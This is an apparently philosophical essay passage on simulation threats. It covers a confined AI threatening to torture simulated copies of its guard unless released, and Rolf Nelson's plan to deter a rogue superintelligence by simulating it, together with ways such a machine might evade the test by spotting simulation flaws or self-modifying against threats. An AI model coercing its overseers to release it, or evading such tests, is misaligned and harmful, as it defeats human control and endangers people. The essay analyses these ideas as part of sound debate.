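A message makes it much harder to believe that opposing simulators balance exactly. Suppose simulators who punish refusers and simulators who punish payers seem equally likely at first. The first kind demand money with threats 1% of the time. The second kind make the same demand 0.1% of the time, as a lie or to see who gives in to bullies. Once you hear the demand, the first kind is ten times as likely as the second. Pranksters make such demands too, which lowers the probability of both kinds but leaves the ratio at ten to one.

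If the second kind of simulator were equally likely to send messages, the ratio would stay at one to one, and the message would be no evidence about whether paying helps or hurts. If the second kind were more likely to send them, receiving a threat would be a reason to refuse.

Readers of Yudkowsky's post argued over which of these is right. One said that the general honesty of human beings is no reason to believe a speaker who claims to come from outside the world, because either he isn't human or he has begun with an outrageous lie for profit. Another answered that he would still be a thinking being, so his words should have some connection to his acts, even if it is weaker. A third suggested that he might be threatening people just to test them. This is more plausible for a simulator, who doesn't need your money, than for a robber. But the right answer to such a test isn't obvious, since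 he might be looking for courage or for a willingness to make a small sacrifice to prevent a great harm.

So the many-gods reply is much stronger against Roko's machine than against the voice in the kitchen. The leverage penalty in *Pascal's Muggle* leads to a similar contrast, because it makes a threat count in proportion to the evidence for it, and a silent simulator has supplied none.

### Guessing what simulators want

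Robin Hanson tried to work out the aims of silent simulators nine years before Roko's post. In *How To Live In A Simulation* (2001), he argues that you should base decisions on a weighted average over the worlds you might be living in. If your acts would have different consequences in a simulation, and you care about those consequences, then any nonzero chance that you are in one should have some influence on what you do.

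He infers the simulators' aims by analogy with the simulations people make today, many of which are for entertainment. In one of his examples, a visitor from the future has ordered a simulation of a single party at the turn of the millennium for a night out. The simulation includes only what the guests can see. If the visitor wanders into the street, the simulator may erase the people at the party to make room for passers-by. A guest who knew this would try to stop anyone leaving and make sure everybody had a good time, and would see little point in saving for retirement.

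You can't know that you are at such a party, but Hanson thinks the possibilities, on average, favor certain behavior. He thinks you should live more for today, because few simulations will run through the whole of history, and care a little less about distant strangers, since some of them may be crude programs, like film extras. He also recommends being entertaining and keeping famous people happy, in case one of them is a visitor. And if our descendants like to play a moral God, he thinks you should live in a way they would praise.

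None of this depends on astronomical harms, so a small probability has only a small effect. If there is a one-in-1,000 chance that the world will stop tonight, £1,000 in a pension is worth about £1 less to you.

Hanson's advice still runs into the problem of the sign. On his account, being entertaining might include being violent or outrageous, which a moral God would presumably dislike. He suggests that simulators might end a simulation if too many people in it become confident that they are simulated, but that too few might also be a problem, because the real history probably contained some people who said they were simulated. His analogies are a sensible starting point, but they don't provide a way to weigh one kind of simulator against another.

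An opinion piece in the Los Angeles Times (2022) doubts that we can learn much from the analogy. If today's simulations are a good guide, long-lasting ones are rare, and the creator could be a sadistic teenager about to cause a disaster. If they aren't a good guide, we know even less. In *On whether we're living in a simulation*, the computer scientist Scott Aaronson says that if he could never tell, even in principle, whether he was in a simulation, he might rank the question very low among his worries.

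### Promising better simulations

Some people have proposed creating a rival simulator on purpose. One reader of the confined machine's threat suggested that the guard promise that, if he ever builds a friendly superintelligence, he will have it spend a good part of a galaxy's resources simulating guards in exactly his present situation. Every simulated guard who refuses to release the machine would get a surprise party and then a blissful life. The confined machine has only the computing power in its box, so it could simulate far fewer guards. A guard who hears the threat should then expect to be one of those who will be rewarded for refusing.

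This resembles the brains that Elga's Dr. Evil could have installed, except that the guard can only promise to make his copies. Suppose the machine has made a million copies to torture, and the guard promises to make a trillion to reward and has a 1 in 1,000 chance of doing so. This example ignores the harm of releasing the machine.

- Under self-indication, what matters is the expected number of copies. A thousandth of a trillion is a billion, so a reward is a thousand times as likely as torture. Refusing is better unless the torture is more than a thousand times as bad as the reward is good.
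- Under self-sampling with only the guard and his copies in the reference class, there is a 99.9% chance that the guard never delivers, and then nearly everyone in his position faces torture. Refusing is better only if the reward is about 999 times as good as the torture is bad. Promising more copies makes almost no difference.

The promise also has the same weakness as Roko's threat. Once the danger is over, creating the copies can't help the guard, and it would use up a great many stars. He is perhaps more likely to keep his word than a torturer, since many people would be glad to create happy lives anyway. Another reader pointed out that somebody has to release at least one superintelligence to collect the resources. The plan also offers no comfort to a person who thinks that no amount of happiness could make up for extreme suffering.

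It works even less well against the voice in the kitchen. If the speaker does run your world, any simulations you create will run on his computer.

### Deterring a machine with a simulation

Rolf Nelson had proposed in 2007 that people could use a threat of this kind themselves. Imagine that in 2040 somebody will create either a friendly superintelligence or a rogue one. The rogue's only goal is to calculate some quantity to 400 decimal places, and it will turn the Earth into a computer to do so, killing everyone. Nelson would announce publicly, years in advance, what he would do if the friendly machine came first:

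1. Around 2050, he would ask it to create a copy of the rogue machine that might have existed, with the same goals and the same observations.
2. He would let the copy run until it was about to decide whether to destroy humanity.
3. If it attacked, he would switch it off before it finished its calculation. If it spared us, he would let it finish.

A real rogue machine that had read the announcement couldn't tell whether it was the original or the copy. Let t be its credence that it is the copy. Suppose it has a 99.9% chance of finishing the calculation if it takes the Earth and a 99% chance if it leaves us alone. Taking the Earth works only if it is the original, so the chance of finishing that way is (1 − t) × 99.9%, and sparing us is better when t is more than about 0.9%. The threat needs no immense punishment, because sparing us would lower the original's chance of finishing by only 0.9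 percentage points.

In a more ambitious version, Nelson would ask the friendly machine which promise would have worked best and then act as though he had made that promise.

The plan could work only on a machine whose goal a simulation can satisfy. A calculation is just as good inside a simulation, but a machine that wants real paperclips gains nothing from simulated ones. A rogue machine might also have any of countless goals, and nobody could simulate them all. A defender answered that a random sample would do, as long as each machine thought it likely enough that the sample included it. A sceptic replied that there are so many mathematical constants somebody might want that, even among those, any one machine's chance of being included would be negligible. The machine might also spot flaws in the simulation, or destroy the world before considering whether it was in one. An early defender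 of the idea conceded that it would probably fail but thought it might be worth trying, given what was at stake.

*Message to Any Future AI* later extended "Rolf Nelson's attack" by adding simulations inside simulations, so a machine that escaped one test couldn't be sure it wasn't in another.

The most interesting objection is that the rogue machine could alter itself, before it looks at the outside world, so that it doesn't respond to threats. Anyone who simulated it from the beginning would see this and know that the threat was useless. A commenter replied that Nelson could resolve to carry out the threat regardless, which would give the machine less reason to alter itself. Nelson and the machine would then be in another commitment race, even though they will never both exist.
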